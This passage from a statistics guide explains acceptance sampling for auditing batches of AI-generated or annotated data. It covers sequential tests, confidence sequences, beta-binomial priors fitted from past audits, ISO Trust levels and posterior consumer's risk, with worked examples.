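| Double sample of 69 + 69 | 103 | 119 | 105 | 138 |
| Wald's sequential test | 85 | 113 | 71 | the whole batch |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or smaller risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test at the two stated rates. The theorem does not cover rates in between, where the sequential test can run for a long time. At 3% wrong answers, about 31% of batches would still be undecided after 130 pairs.

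Plans with a few stages provide most of the benefit. Hald and Møller's *Multiple Sampling Plans of Given Strength for the Poisson and Binomial Distributions* (1976) compared plans for distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 3%. At 1%, a single sample took 398 items, while two stages took 302 on average, three took 269 and seven took 252. In general, the seven-stage plans needed about 10% more inspection than Wald's test at the two stated rates, and the two-stage plans about 30% more. However, a seven-stage plan can require up to 1.7 times as many items as the single sample, compared with 1.12 times for a two-stage plan.

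The risks of a published multi-stage plan should be recalculated before use. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan with up to six samples of 46 as very similar to its single-sample plan for 1% and 5%. In the running example, the multi-stage plan needs only about 71 pairs on average for a good batch, but it accepts a batch with 5% wrong answers 12.6% of the time, over the 10% limit.

An open-ended test is also hard to schedule. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping Wald's test at the single-sample size and deciding there by the single plan's acceptance number. With Wald's usual thresholds, this breaks the risk guarantees, although they write that the guarantees still hold. In the running example, some bad batches that would fail on the full sample of 132 pairs pass early, at pair 55 or 95. These add to the bad batches that pass at the end and raise the consumer's risk to about 13%.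 A team that wants a cap should calculate the risks of the whole capped test and adjust the thresholds until those risks are within the stated limits.

Sequential plans also depend on the order of inspection. The auditor should inspect the pairs in the order she drew them, because if she sorts them by template, the first 55 may come from a small part of the batch. The plans in BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* are mainly for samples from a process. The standard allows them for an isolated batch if the batch is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10%, which fits the 100,000 pairs.

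### Acceptance sampling on annotated datasets

Klie and colleagues compared these methods with the more familiar approach of estimating the error rate. The estimate takes the form of a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, at 95% confidence, 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. They used two sets of requirements:

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad rate | 1% and 3% | 2% and 5% |
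| Producer's and consumer's risk | 1% and 10% | 5% and 20% |
| Confidence interval | ±1 point at 99% | ±2 points at 95% |

They then simulated 1,000 inspections of each of two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with the names marked, had errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences, or 6.4%. They counted a sentence as wrong if any name in it was marked wrongly. IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, had 499 errors among 24,799 reviews, or 2.0%.

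The plans rejected CoNLL-2003 almost every time, as they should, since its error rate exceeds both bad levels. IMDB lies between the strict good and bad levels, and there the verdicts were mixed. Under the relaxed requirements most methods accepted it, though Wald's test without a cap was an exception. The sample sizes, averaged where the method can stop early, were:

| Method | CoNLL-2003, strict | CoNLL-2003, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
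|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sample, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential test, capped | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval, assuming the good rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, assuming the bad rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |

The table's sample sizes for single sampling do not match the stated risks. For the relaxed requirements, searching with the binomial formula gives n = 226 and c = 8, but the table lists sample sizes of 278 and 305. For the strict requirements, the search gives n = 590 and c = 12, which would be enough for IMDB, but the table lists 682. The listed sizes are about right for consumer's risks of 10% and 5%, half those stated. A figure caption also gives (425, 8) as the relaxed plan for a batch of 1,000, which can't be right because that plan would reject a batch at the good level about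 half the time.

These discrepancies make acceptance sampling appear to need larger samples than it does. On IMDB with the relaxed requirements, the listed single sample of 305 items is larger than the 260 for the narrower of the two interval calculations, but the recalculated sample of 226 is smaller.

Klie and colleagues report sample sizes up to 50% smaller, based on calculations for the capped sequential test with a batch of 1,000. In the simulations, that test used 53% fewer items than the smaller interval calculation on IMDB with the strict requirements, and 89% fewer on CoNLL-2003, where the batch was so far above the limit that it failed quickly. Capping can raise the consumer's risk, so part of this reduction may come from weaker protection. The listed single samples were 27% and 31% smaller under the strict requirements, and their guarantee is easier to check.

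If the team needs the error rate itself, for example to document a dataset, it still has to check enough items to estimate it. Klie and colleagues add that nobody has yet tested the savings in a live annotation project, and that the sequential test loses its advantage if most batches have error rates between the two stated rates.

### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

Suppose an auditor knows the limits in the search table: no wrong answers in 45 pairs, at most one in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. Each limit, used alone, gives a batch with 5% wrong answers at most a 10% chance of passing. If she instead checks at all four points and accepts the batch as soon as it meets any of the limits, that chance rises to 19.9%, because the batch has four opportunities to pass.

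The risk of wrongly accepting grows with more looks. If she kept sampling indefinitely from a process with a 5% defect rate, and applied a fixed-sample criterion with a 10% risk at every look, she would be certain to accept it eventually. The problem is that each limit in the search table assumes one look at a sample size chosen in advance. Wald's test and the double plan can stop early without this problem because their calculations include every point at which they can stop.

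The same thing happens less deliberately when a batch narrowly fails and someone suggests inspecting "a few more to be sure". If the team extends the sample only after failures, bad batches get a second chance to pass, while batches that passed are never rechecked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, studied audits of filters that decide which documents people will review. In their scheme, the auditor can decide when to stop based on the labels seen so far, but must specify the rule for doing so, and establish that it is valid, before seeing any labels. If designers use the audit labels to improve a filter that failed, they need either fresh labels to certify the new version or a method for repeated testing built in from the start.

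One such method is error spending, which divides the permitted risk among the planned looks. If the auditor gave each of her four looks a quarter of the 10%, the last look would need 173 pairs with at most three wrong answers, compared with 132 pairs in the single plan. The consumer's risk would stay below 10%, but good batches would fail more often unless she also raised the acceptance numbers.

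*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluations of language models, appeals to the Bayesian stopping rule principle: the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so inferences from it remain valid whatever made the researcher stop. An auditor who finds three wrong answers in 132 has the same posterior whether she planned that sample size or stopped there on impulse. The consumer's risk, however, does depend on when the auditor may stop, because it measures how often a procedure accepts batches at one fixed bad rate.

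*Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes* (Spencer and Kevan de Lopez, 2017) describes a plan for an organisation that wants to state a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of its 300 records are wrong. With a prior that makes every number of wrong records equally likely, the organisation can say so after inspecting 50 records with no errors, 77 with one or 101 with two. Having several stopping points increases the chance of a false statement, so the paper calculates that chance separately. With at most 103 records inspected, it stayed below 10% for true error rates above 5%. An auditor who stops on a posterior can do the same calculation and report both the posterior probability and the chance of a false statement.

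### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the auditor check the results after every item without planning the checks in advance. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that all of them contain the true rate with a stated probability. She can stop whenever she likes because the guarantee covers every interval in the series.

The construction resembles a bet against a particular defect rate. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out a rate of 5%. She starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) for each correct answer and by 0.2 for each wrong one. If the true rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1, so the bet is fair. At higher rates she loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake that can never go negative has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value in a fair or losing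 game. If her stake reaches 10, she can therefore accept the batch with a consumer's risk of at most 10%, however often she has checked the results.

The freedom to look at any time requires more inspection for the same number of wrong answers:

| Wrong answers found | Pairs needed with a single planned look | Pairs needed with unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 56 |
| 1 | 77 | 96 |
| 2 | 105 | 136 |
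| 3 | 132 | 176 |

The last column is almost identical to the acceptance points of Wald's test, which uses the reciprocal of the same ratio. To build a full confidence sequence, the auditor places such bets against every possible defect rate and keeps the rates that have not been ruled out. She can accept once the whole interval lies below the bad level, and she also gets an estimate of the rate, which Wald's test doesn't provide directly.

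*CELEUS* (2026) applies this betting method to evaluations of language models on a fixed pool of test items. Its interval first describes the pool, where the only randomness comes from choosing which items to label. The interval needs a further correction before it applies to the population behind the pool. Auditors of AI data take the same step when they generalize from a batch to the process that produced it.

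### ATLAS and the cost of auditing labels

The wildlife study by Lin and colleagues, published in October 2026, combines a confidence sequence with a method for choosing which labels to check. Their system, ATLAS, groups records by submitted label and, where useful, by source, such as the camera station. It uses the reviews so far to predict how often each group's labels are wrong. It then tends to pick the next record from large groups with uncertain error rates, but every remaining record has some chance of being picked.

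To allow for this uneven sampling, ATLAS starts from the predicted rate for the whole dataset and corrects it after each new review, weighting the correction by the record's chance of selection. Bad predictions make the audit longer but don't invalidate the interval.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on four datasets with corrected labels: the Kenyan wildlife records, two image collections and a corrected version of CoNLL-2003. They ran 100 simulated audits of each, stopping when the interval for the error rate was within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The median numbers of reviews were:

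| Method | Wildlife records | CIFAR-10N (images) | ReImageNet (images) | CleanCoNLL (names in text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, choosing what to review | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS, random selection | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Earlier confidence sequence | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| Serfling's bound, one planned look | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |
| Normal approximation, one planned look | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

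ATLAS achieves much of its improvement over the earlier confidence sequence even with random selection, so most of the improvement comes from the better interval. Choosing what to review saves another 26% on the wildlife records but only 4% on CleanCoNLL. Lin and colleagues explain that choosing helps only when some groups are much more uncertain than others. A team with 2,000 similar templates should therefore expect little benefit from it, while a team with a few suspect templates could gain more.

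The last row shows how many extra reviews the guarantee can require. The normal approximation needs about half as many reviews on ReImageNet and fewer than half on CleanCoNLL, but it allows the auditor to check the results only once and is unreliable for small error rates. In this comparison it also used the true variance, which a real auditor would not know. One rival sequential method had a median of 233 reviews on CleanCoNLL, lower than ATLAS, but about a quarter of its audits failed to reach the required precision within 5,000 reviews.

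ATLAS would usually be more than the team needs for a simple decision on the 100,000 pairs. Even its smallest audit took 281 reviews, about twice the single sample of 132, because it estimated a rate to within two percentage points. It is worth considering when the team needs that estimate anyway, or when the audit has no set end, for example because reviewers work through items as they find time.

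Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version that gives up the guarantee and relies on a model of how labels go wrong. Estimating the diversity of species in the wildlife records to within 5% took a median of 250 reviews. The 95.5% interval contained the true value when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 audits, but it contained the true value at every check in only 71. Someone who had stopped for another reason, such as a deadline or a pleasing result, could therefore have been wrong more often than the stated 4.5%.

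## Setting the prior from past batches

The plan (132, 3) does not use results from earlier audits of similar batches. A team that has kept those results can do better by turning them into a beta prior, which the new sample then updates. Deciding how much weight to give the old results is difficult, because a prior that is too strong can outweigh a bad sample.

### Fitting a prior to earlier audits

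Suppose the pipeline behind the 100,000 pairs has already produced ten batches, and an auditor checked 200 random pairs from each. She found 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 10 and 14 wrong answers. The total is 40 wrong answers in 2,000 pairs, a mean defect rate of 2%.

If every batch had a defect rate of exactly 2%, the counts would still vary by chance, with a variance of 200 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9. Their actual variance is 19.2, almost five times as large, so the batches themselves must differ. The beta-binomial distribution allows for this. Each batch has its own defect rate, which comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the count in the sample is binomial at that rate. If μ is the mean defect rate, *Beta-binomial model for meta-analysis of odds ratios* gives the variance of the count in a sample of n as

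$$n\mu(1-\mu)\,[1+(n-1)\rho], \qquad \rho=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two items from one batch are than two items from different batches. It is zero if all batches have the same defect rate.

The auditor can estimate ρ from the spread of her results. For k batches with samples of equal size, Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, give the formula

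$$\hat\rho=\frac{nS}{k(n-1)\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

where p̂ is the mean of the observed rates and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. In the example S is 0.0048, and ρ comes to 0.0246 − 0.0050, or 0.0196. The sum a + b is 1/ρ − 1, which is 50. Dividing it according to the mean of 2% gives a = 1 and b = 49. The history therefore supports a Beta(1, 49) prior, with an 8% probability that the next batch has more than 5% wrong answers.

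She should then compare the fitted prior with the history it came from:

| Result in a sample of 200 | Batches in the history | Predicted by Beta(1, 49) | Predicted if every batch had a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers | 3 of 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Ten or more wrong answers | 2 of 10 | 11% | 0.7% |

The fit is rough because it uses only ten batches. Computing the variance with a divisor of nine instead of ten, as statisticians often do for small samples, lowers a + b from 50 to 44.

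If the samples differ in size, the calculation needs weights that depend on ρ, so software repeats it until the result stops changing, or fits both parameters by maximum likelihood. With ρ at 0.0196, a batch with 1,000 checked pairs gets only 19% more weight than a batch with 200, because the additional pairs give more information about that batch but none about how batches differ. For setting a prior, auditing many batches lightly is therefore better than auditing a few thoroughly.

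The history must also include rejected batches. Suppose the team had rejected the two worst batches and recorded only the other eight. The same formula would give roughly Beta(3.9, 381), with a mean of 1% and the weight of 385 inspected pairs instead of 50. This prior would make a bad batch seem practically impossible.

### Why pooling makes the prior too confident

A Beta(40, 1960) prior, which pools the whole history of 40 wrong answers in 2,000 pairs, is too narrow. It has the same mean as Beta(1, 49) but 40 times the weight, and it gives a probability of less than one in a billion to a defect rate above 5%, even though two of the ten samples had 5% or more wrong answers.

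The 2,000 pairs give a fairly good estimate of the long-run average, but the auditor needs to predict the next batch, and she has only ten past batches to show how much batches vary. Suppose she finds 8 wrong answers in 132 pairs from the new batch. With the pooled prior, the posterior mean is 2.3%, and she would attribute the sample to bad luck. With Beta(1, 49), the posterior mean is 4.9%, and the probability that the rate exceeds 5% is about 45%.

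Young-Xu and Chan show the same effect in medical data. They combined 41 groups of patients taking an antifungal drug. The share who stopped treatment because of side effects ranged from 0% to 12% across groups. Pooling all 3,002 patients gave an average of 3.7% with a standard error of 0.34 points. The beta-binomial fit, Beta(1.24, 34.73), gave an average of 3.4% with a standard error of 0.59 points. They also cite a simulation by Ennis and Bi in which ignoring differences between groups raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to 44%.

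A standard textbook example uses tumour counts from 70 earlier control groups of laboratory rats as the history. R Documentation's *rats* gives the fitted prior as Beta(1.4, 8.6), so the 70 groups together carry only as much weight as ten animals when predicting the next group. The University of Illinois' course notes on the same data, *Bayesian Hierarchical Model*, reject pooling because the data are inconsistent with it, and reject analysing each experiment separately because that gives no way to predict a new one.

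### Using an expert's judgement

A new pipeline has no history, so the prior has to come from someone who knows similar pipelines. When reliable data are lacking, Göb and colleagues accept expert opinion gathered in interviews or panels, but not arbitrary guesses. In their simple method, the expert gives the mean defect rate and one quantile, such as the rate she is 95% sure the batch will not exceed. These two numbers determine a and b.

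Suppose the expert expects 2% wrong answers on average and is 95% sure that the rate is below 4%. A numerical search gives approximately Beta(3.5, 171.5), which carries as much weight as 175 inspected pairs. If the expert is instead 95% sure that the rate is below 6%, the weight falls to about 50 pairs. Few people can reliably tell these two degrees of confidence apart, so the auditor should ask about the quantile in more than one way. The auditor can also tell the expert how much weight the answer implies, since an expert who learns that her opinion will count for more than the whole sample of 132 may want to revise it.

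If the auditor fixes a at 1, the simple choice for rare defects, the expert needs to supply only one number. With a mean m, b is 1/m − 1. With a rate q that she is 90% sure the batch will not exceed, it is

$$b=\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For q = 5%, b is about 45 and the mean is 2.2%.

### Outlier batches

Hald reported that, in his experience, a beta-binomial distribution describes most batch histories rather well. Sooner or later, though, a process goes out of control, and quality is worse until somebody notices and corrects the fault. Hald called batches from these periods outliers and left them out of the prior, which describes only normal production.

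In an AI pipeline, an outlier might come from a prompt that someone changed by mistake, new annotators who started before finishing their training, or a broken filter that let empty answers through. If the change is permanent, later batches will resemble the outlier, and the team needs a new prior.

Leaving out one batch can change the prior substantially. If the batch with 14 wrong answers came from a week when a filter was broken and is excluded, the other nine give approximately Beta(1.3, 90). The mean falls from 2% to 1.4%, and the probability of a rate above 5% falls from 8% to 2%. A count of 14 does not by itself show that anything broke, because under Beta(1, 49) there is a 35% chance that at least one of ten samples will contain 14 or more wrong answers. The auditor should therefore exclude a batch only if the team's records show a specific fault.

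A prior fitted without outlier batches gives no protection against the next outlier. Hald solved this by adding a separate restriction to the plan, such as a fixed limit on the probability of accepting a batch at the bad level. The restriction also ensures that some inspection always happens, however good the history looks. For the 100,000 pairs, the team could use the prior to choose among only those plans that accept a batch with 5% wrong answers at most 10% of the time.

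### When the sample contradicts the prior

Bayes' rule combines a prior with a sample even when the two conflict badly. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* gives the example of a Beta(1, 200) prior, with a mean of 0.5%, and a sample in which 10 of 20 items are defective. The posterior is Beta(11, 210), with a mean of only 5%, but a sensible inspector would conclude from such a sample that the prior was wrong.

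The paper's remedy is to build this doubt into the prior. It mixes two beta distributions, with 80% of the probability on the informed prior and 20% on a vague one such as Beta(0.5, 0.5), which counts for a single item. The sample then updates both distributions and also the weights between them. If m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the observed sample under the informed and the vague prior, the new weight of the informed prior is

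$$w'=\frac{0.8\,m_1}{0.8\,m_1+0.2\,m_2}$$

With 10 defects in 20 items, the sample's probability is about 3 in a trillion under the informed prior (m₁) and 3.1% under the vague prior (m₂). The informed prior's weight therefore falls from 80% to about 4 in 10 billion. The posterior is then almost entirely the vague prior updated by the sample, with a mean of 50%.

Less extreme samples change the weights gradually. The next table uses Beta(1, 49) as the informed prior and a sample of 50 pairs:

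| Wrong answers in 50 | Posterior mean, Beta(1, 49) alone | New weight of the informed prior | Posterior mean, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 91% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 7.0% | 61% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 13.0% | 2% | 24.3% |

Using the mixture hardly changes the result when the sample agrees with the history, and largely removes the history's influence when it does not. Someone must also choose the 80% and the vague distribution. In the paper, the 80% is simply the user's confidence in her prior information. A team with a long record could instead use the share of past batches that were not outliers.

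Beta(0.5, 0.5) is also an odd description of a faulty batch, because it gives a 50% probability that more than half the answers are wrong. If faults in this pipeline typically produce about 10% wrong answers, Beta(1, 9) is a better second component. It also shifts weight away from the informed prior sooner, so that six wrong answers in 50 reduce that prior's weight to 33% instead of 61%.

### Discounting old data

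*Bayesian Framework for Acceptance Sampling* (2025) warns that if each batch's posterior becomes the prior for the next, the prior soon holds so much information that new samples hardly affect it. In the running example, ten rounds would turn Beta(1, 49) into Beta(41, 2009), which repeats the mistake of pooling.

The paper's solution is to let data age. Before each inspection, the auditor multiplies both parameters by

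$$r=e^{-t/d}$$

where t is the time since the last inspection and d is a constant, for which the paper suggests 6 to 12 months in many settings. It calls d a half-life, but after a time d only 37% of the weight remains. The weight actually halves after about 0.69d, which is 243 days if d is 350.

If every sample has size n and inspections are evenly spaced, the total weight after each inspection approaches n/(1 − r). For monthly samples of 132 and d = 350 days, that is about 1,600 pairs. Even after discounting, the prior for each new batch would then outweigh the batch's sample by eleven to one. To keep the prior's weight at 50 pairs, d would have to be about 23 days. It therefore makes more sense to decide how many pairs the history should count for and calculate d from that than to start from a number of months.

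The method is flawed because discounting old evidence can make the inspector more optimistic, as the paper's own figures show. In one example, an inspector starts from Beta(1, 1) and finds no defects in seven samples of ten. The mean defect rate ends at 1.4% without ageing, but at 0.4% with d = 350 days and inspections 100 days apart. The estimate is lower with ageing because the discount also shrinks the first parameter, which is the only allowance for defects when none have been found. In another example, the required sample falls from 16 items to one by the fourth inspection and stays there, although ageing was meant to keep inspection meaningful. One way to repair this is to discount only the accumulated data and leave the starting prior intact. In the example with seven samples, this gives about Beta(1, 36) and a mean of 2.7%.

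The paper also says that its procedure is unsuitable if the defect rate varies randomly from batch to batch, as it appears to in the ten batches above. Discounting suits a process that drifts slowly, such as annotation by a team that is gaining experience. For batches that differ at random, the auditor should fit a beta-binomial distribution to the recent history and drop results that are too old to be relevant. The ready-made plans in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* assume that earlier tests took place within the previous two or three months.

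### After a new model version

A new version of the generating model can change the defect rate suddenly, and discounting past batches by age won't account for that. For example, a prior from the first version of the scam-conversation dataset would have been useless for the second. The direction of the change is also hard to predict, since a model that is better overall may be worse at the kind of question in the batch.

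The team should therefore reset the prior after any change that could plausibly affect how many answers are wrong, including a new model version, rewritten prompts, a different annotation vendor or a revised definition of a defect. Moving the same pipeline to another server would not normally require a reset. Scaling down the old parameters is a poor way to reset. For example, cutting Beta(1, 49) to a fifth of its weight gives Beta(0.2, 9.8), which raises the probability that fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong from 5% to 43%.

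A better choice is a wide prior with its first parameter at 1, such as Beta(1, 9), or a mixture in which the old prior has much less than 80% of the weight. The team can then inspect the first new batch under a plan that needs no prior, such as (132, 3), and compare the result with what the old prior predicted. Under Beta(1, 49), the probability of ten or more wrong answers in 132 was only 4%, so that many would suggest the process has become worse. Several results in a row that are consistent with the old prior would justify using the old history again, but a single one doesn't prove that nothing changed.

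A team that changes models often can also keep a separate record of the first batch after each change. A beta distribution fitted to those batches is the natural prior for the next version.

### Trust levels in ISO 28596

ISO 28596 lets users apply prior information without any calculation. The user chooses a tolerance (the largest acceptable defect rate), a confidence level between 70% and 99%, and one of three levels of Trust. The standard prescribes low Trust when earlier experience is absent or bad, mid Trust when there is weak evidence of good performance or strong evidence of middling performance, and high Trust when there is strong evidence of good performance.

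The plans use double sampling, and a batch passes on the first sample only if that sample contains no defects. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence level of 70%, the plans are:

| Trust | First sample | Defects that reject at once | Second sample | Most defects allowed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 4 | 260 | 14 |
| Mid | 30 | 4 | 120 | 7 |
| High | 24 | 5 | 103 | 5 |

Higher Trust reduces inspection but weakens protection if the trust is misplaced. A batch with just over 5% defects passes on the first sample alone about 16% of the time at low Trust and 29% at high Trust. ISO expects the prospect of smaller samples to encourage suppliers to improve quality.

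Given the history of ten batches, an auditor could defend mid Trust at most, because two of the samples had 5% or more wrong answers. After a new model version, she would have to return to low Trust. The Trust scale is coarser than a fitted prior, but it is easier to explain to a vendor and harder to adjust to get a convenient plan.

### When producer and consumer disagree

The producer usually knows more about the process than the consumer does, and has more reason to be optimistic. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991), in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, treat this as a problem of persuasion. A consumer has to choose between two decisions, and a manufacturer who holds a different view offers to carry out an agreed type of experiment, hoping to change the consumer's mind. Lindley and Singpurwalla work out how much experimentation should take place.

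In the running example, suppose the data team holds the prior Beta(1, 49), while the team that trains the model is more sceptical and holds Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%. The training team will use the batch if the probability of more than 5% wrong answers is at most 5%. To meet that standard, the data team would need 10 correct pairs in a row under its own prior, and the training team would need 50. If one answer is wrong, they would need 44 and 84 pairs in total. The difference is 40 pairs in both cases because the second parameters of the priors differ by 40. At three minutes a pair, settling the disagreement takes two more hours of review.

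The teams also disagree about the chance that all 50 random pairs in the test will be correct. The data team puts it at 49% and the training team at 15%, so the data team may think the inspection is worth paying for when the training team does not.

In *Adversarial Life Testing* (1993), Lindley and Singpurwalla again let the two sides agree on the statistical model but hold different priors. They require the manufacturer to know the consumer's criteria for accepting and rejecting. So here the training team should state its prior and its 5% limit before the data team pays for the review.

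*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* describes how such a negotiation might go. The consumer, whose prior is Beta(1, 9), wants at most a 5% probability that an accepted batch has more than 10% defects, and proposes a sample of 20 with no defects allowed. The producer, whose prior is Beta(1, 26), replies that three items would be enough. The consumer then decides whether to inspect fewer than 20. She may rely on her own prior alone, especially if the producer is unknown and has no inspection records or quality certificates to support its prior. The data team has such records from its ten audited batches, so the training team would need a reason to keep expecting 10% wrong answers.

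## Computing the probability that an accepted batch is bad

Once a team has a prior, it can calculate the probability that an accepted batch is bad. This probability differs from the consumer's risk, which for the plan (132, 3) is the 9.9% chance that a batch with 5% wrong answers passes.

β is the probability that a bad batch is accepted, but Klie and colleagues treat it as the probability that an accepted batch is good. On their reading, tightening β from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance that an accepted batch is good from 10% to 1%. Replacing β with 1 − β would also be wrong, because neither number depends on how many bad batches the team receives.

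*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* gives the example of a plan that rejects 5% of good batches and accepts 25% of bad ones (the consumer's risk). If 20 of 100 batches are bad, the plan accepts 76 of the 80 good batches and 5 of the 20 bad ones, so 6.2% of the 81 accepted batches are bad. If only 4 of 100 batches are bad, the share falls to 1.1%, although the plan and its consumer's risk are the same.

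In general, if a share w of batches is bad and the rest are good, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{w\beta}{w\beta + (1-w)(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose every batch of generated pairs had either 1% wrong answers (good) or 5% (bad). Under the plan (132, 3), 2.5% of accepted batches would be bad if a fifth of all batches were bad, and 29% would be bad if four fifths were. Real batches can have any defect rate, so the full calculation uses a prior over all rates.

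### The risks in JCGM 106 and ISO 3534

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition of the guide JCGM 106, has separate names for these probabilities. The guide deals with measuring a single item, such as a resistor, whose true value must lie within set limits. Göb and colleagues apply it to batches by treating the defect rate as the true value and the number of defects in the sample as the measurement. A batch conforms if its defect rate is at or below a single limit, so if the limit is 5%, a batch with 3% wrong answers conforms.

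They compare the guide's risks with those in ISO 3534-2, ISO's vocabulary of applied statistics:

| Source and type | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3534-2 | Probability of acceptance, given a defect rate above the limit | Probability of rejection, given a defect rate within the limit |
| JCGM 106, specific | Probability that the batch is above the limit, given the sample result that led to acceptance | Probability that the batch is within the limit, given the sample result that led to rejection |
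| JCGM 106, global | Probability that a batch is above the limit and the plan accepts it | Probability that a batch is within the limit and the plan rejects it |

The specific consumer's risk is the posterior consumer's risk, because it is computed from the posterior for one inspected batch. The global risks are averaged over the prior and describe the plan before anyone has drawn a sample.

The guide's example of a resistor factory shows why the denominator matters. Of 100 resistors, 90 conform. The inspection accepts 84, one of which is out of tolerance, and rejects 16, seven of which conform. The global producer's risk is 7%, because it divides the seven rejected conforming resistors by all 100 inspected. Dividing the same seven by the 16 rejected resistors shows that 44% of the rejected resistors conform.

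The guide confuses these two figures in its next example, about ball bearings. It calculates a global producer's risk of 7.5% and concludes that about 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection would conform. But the 7.5% is a share of all bearings, not just those that fail. About 4.2% of the bearings are defective and the inspection catches nearly all of them, so about 11.6% of bearings fail in total. About 650 of every 1,000 failures therefore conform.

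### The posterior for the process and for the rest of the batch

For the process, a Beta(a, b) prior and y defects in n items give the posterior Beta(a + y, b + n − y). The posterior consumer's risk is the probability that this distribution assigns to rates above the limit x. If a is 1 and b is a whole number, the auditor can calculate it with the binomial formula:

$$P(\text{rate} > x \mid y) = \sum_{i=0}^{y} \binom{n+b}{i} x^{i}(1-x)^{n+b-i}$$

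This is the probability of finding at most y defects in n + b items at a defect rate of x. The prior has the same effect as adding b defect-free items to the sample.

The team trains on one particular batch, so it may care more about R, the number of wrong answers among the M = N − n pairs that nobody inspected. If the process had a known rate p, R would follow a binomial distribution. Since p is uncertain, the auditor averages that distribution over the posterior:

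$$P(R=r \mid y) = \int_0^1 \binom{M}{r} p^{r}(1-p)^{M-r}\, \frac{p^{a+y-1}(1-p)^{b+n-y-1}}{B(a+y,\,b+n-y)}\, dp$$

The powers of p and 1 − p combine, and the integral is another beta function:

$$P(R=r \mid y) = \binom{M}{r} \frac{B(a+y+r,\; b+n-y+M-r)}{B(a+y,\; b+n-y)}$$

R has a beta-binomial distribution, like the one fitted to the past audits but with the posterior's parameters. Its mean is M(a + y)/(a + b + n). To find the risk for the whole batch, the auditor adds the y defects she has already found to R.

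The probability that the defect rate is too high is almost the same for the process and for a batch of 100,000 pairs, but the two probabilities can differ greatly when the batch is small. Suppose a batch has only 200 pairs, and the auditor finds three wrong answers in the 132 she inspects. She uses the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every defect rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the process has a defect rate above 5% is then 9.6%. The probability that the batch has a rate above 5% is only 0.8%, because the other 68 pairs would have to contain at least eight wrong answers. The probability that more than 5% of those 68 pairs are wrong is 17.7%, because four wrong answers would be enough. The auditor therefore has to say whether her figure describes the process, the batch or the uninspected pairs.

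### Three wrong answers in 132

For the full batch of 100,000 pairs, these are the posterior probabilities for each result that passes the plan (132, 3), and for the first that fails:

| Wrong answers found | Rate at most 1%, uniform prior | Rate above 5%, uniform prior | Rate at most 1%, Beta(1, 49) | Rate above 5%, Beta(1, 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.1% | 84% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.9% | 54% | 0.1% |
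| 2 | 15% | 3.5% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 9.6% | 11% | 1.8% |
| 4 (rejected) | 1.1% | 20% | 3.6% | 4.9% |

A batch that passes with three wrong answers is probably neither good nor bad. With the uniform prior, its defect rate has about a 5% chance of being at most 1%, about a 10% chance of exceeding 5%, and about an 86% chance of lying in between. Reporting only "accepted" hides the large difference between this batch and one that passed with no wrong answers.

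With three wrong answers and a uniform prior, the posterior consumer's risk is 9.6%, very close to the ordinary consumer's risk of 9.9%. The two are close because a uniform prior adds only one item to the sample in the binomial formula above. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* reports the same agreement for ISO's zero-defect plans with samples of 13 or more. This agreement may help explain why people so easily confuse the two risks. It disappears with a different sample result or prior. With Beta(1, 49), for example, the posterior risk after three wrong answers is 1.8%. The uniform prior is also hard to defend for this pipeline, because it implies that half the answers are wrong on average.

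To calculate the global risks, the auditor weights each row by the probability of that result under the prior. With a Beta(1, 49) prior, the plan accepts 72% of batches. Of all batches, 0.3% exceed the 5% limit and pass, so about 0.4% of accepted batches exceed the limit. On the producer's side, 20% of all batches are within the limit but fail, and these make up 72% of rejected batches.

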